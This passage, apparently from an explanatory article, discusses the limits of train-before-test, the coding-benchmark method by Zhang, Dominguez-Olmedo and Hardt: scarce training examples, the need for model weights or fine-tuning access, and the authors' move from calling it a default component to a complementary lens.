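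Many newer benchmarks provide no examples for supervised training, whereas Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000. NdonnxEval and EsoLang-Bench are far too small to set that many aside. A model could generate practice tasks from a library's documentation, as in PriCoder, but every model would need to train on the same tasks for the training to be equal. Further pre-training on Gleam and MoonBit used the same material for several models, but too few to show whether rankings became more consistent.

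Access to the models is an even bigger obstacle. Train-before-test requires either a model's weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer, and some commercial developers don't make fine-tuning easy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the developers are at fault and that wider use of the method would encourage them to change. For now, testers can't apply it to many of the strongest coding models. Even where a company offers fine-tuning, outsiders may not be able to confirm that its service trains a model the same way a rival's does. The published results may not hold for today's largest models, since they come from models with at most 70 billion weights, most of them from 2025 or earlier.

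Zhang and colleagues describe trained scores as a measure of a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. This is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune an open model on its private library, but a programmer who uses a commercial model as it comes would learn more from an ordinary test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt have also become more cautious in recommending the method. In their October 2025 preprint, they proposed making train-before-test "a default component" of benchmarking, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they call it "a complementary lens" alongside direct testing.
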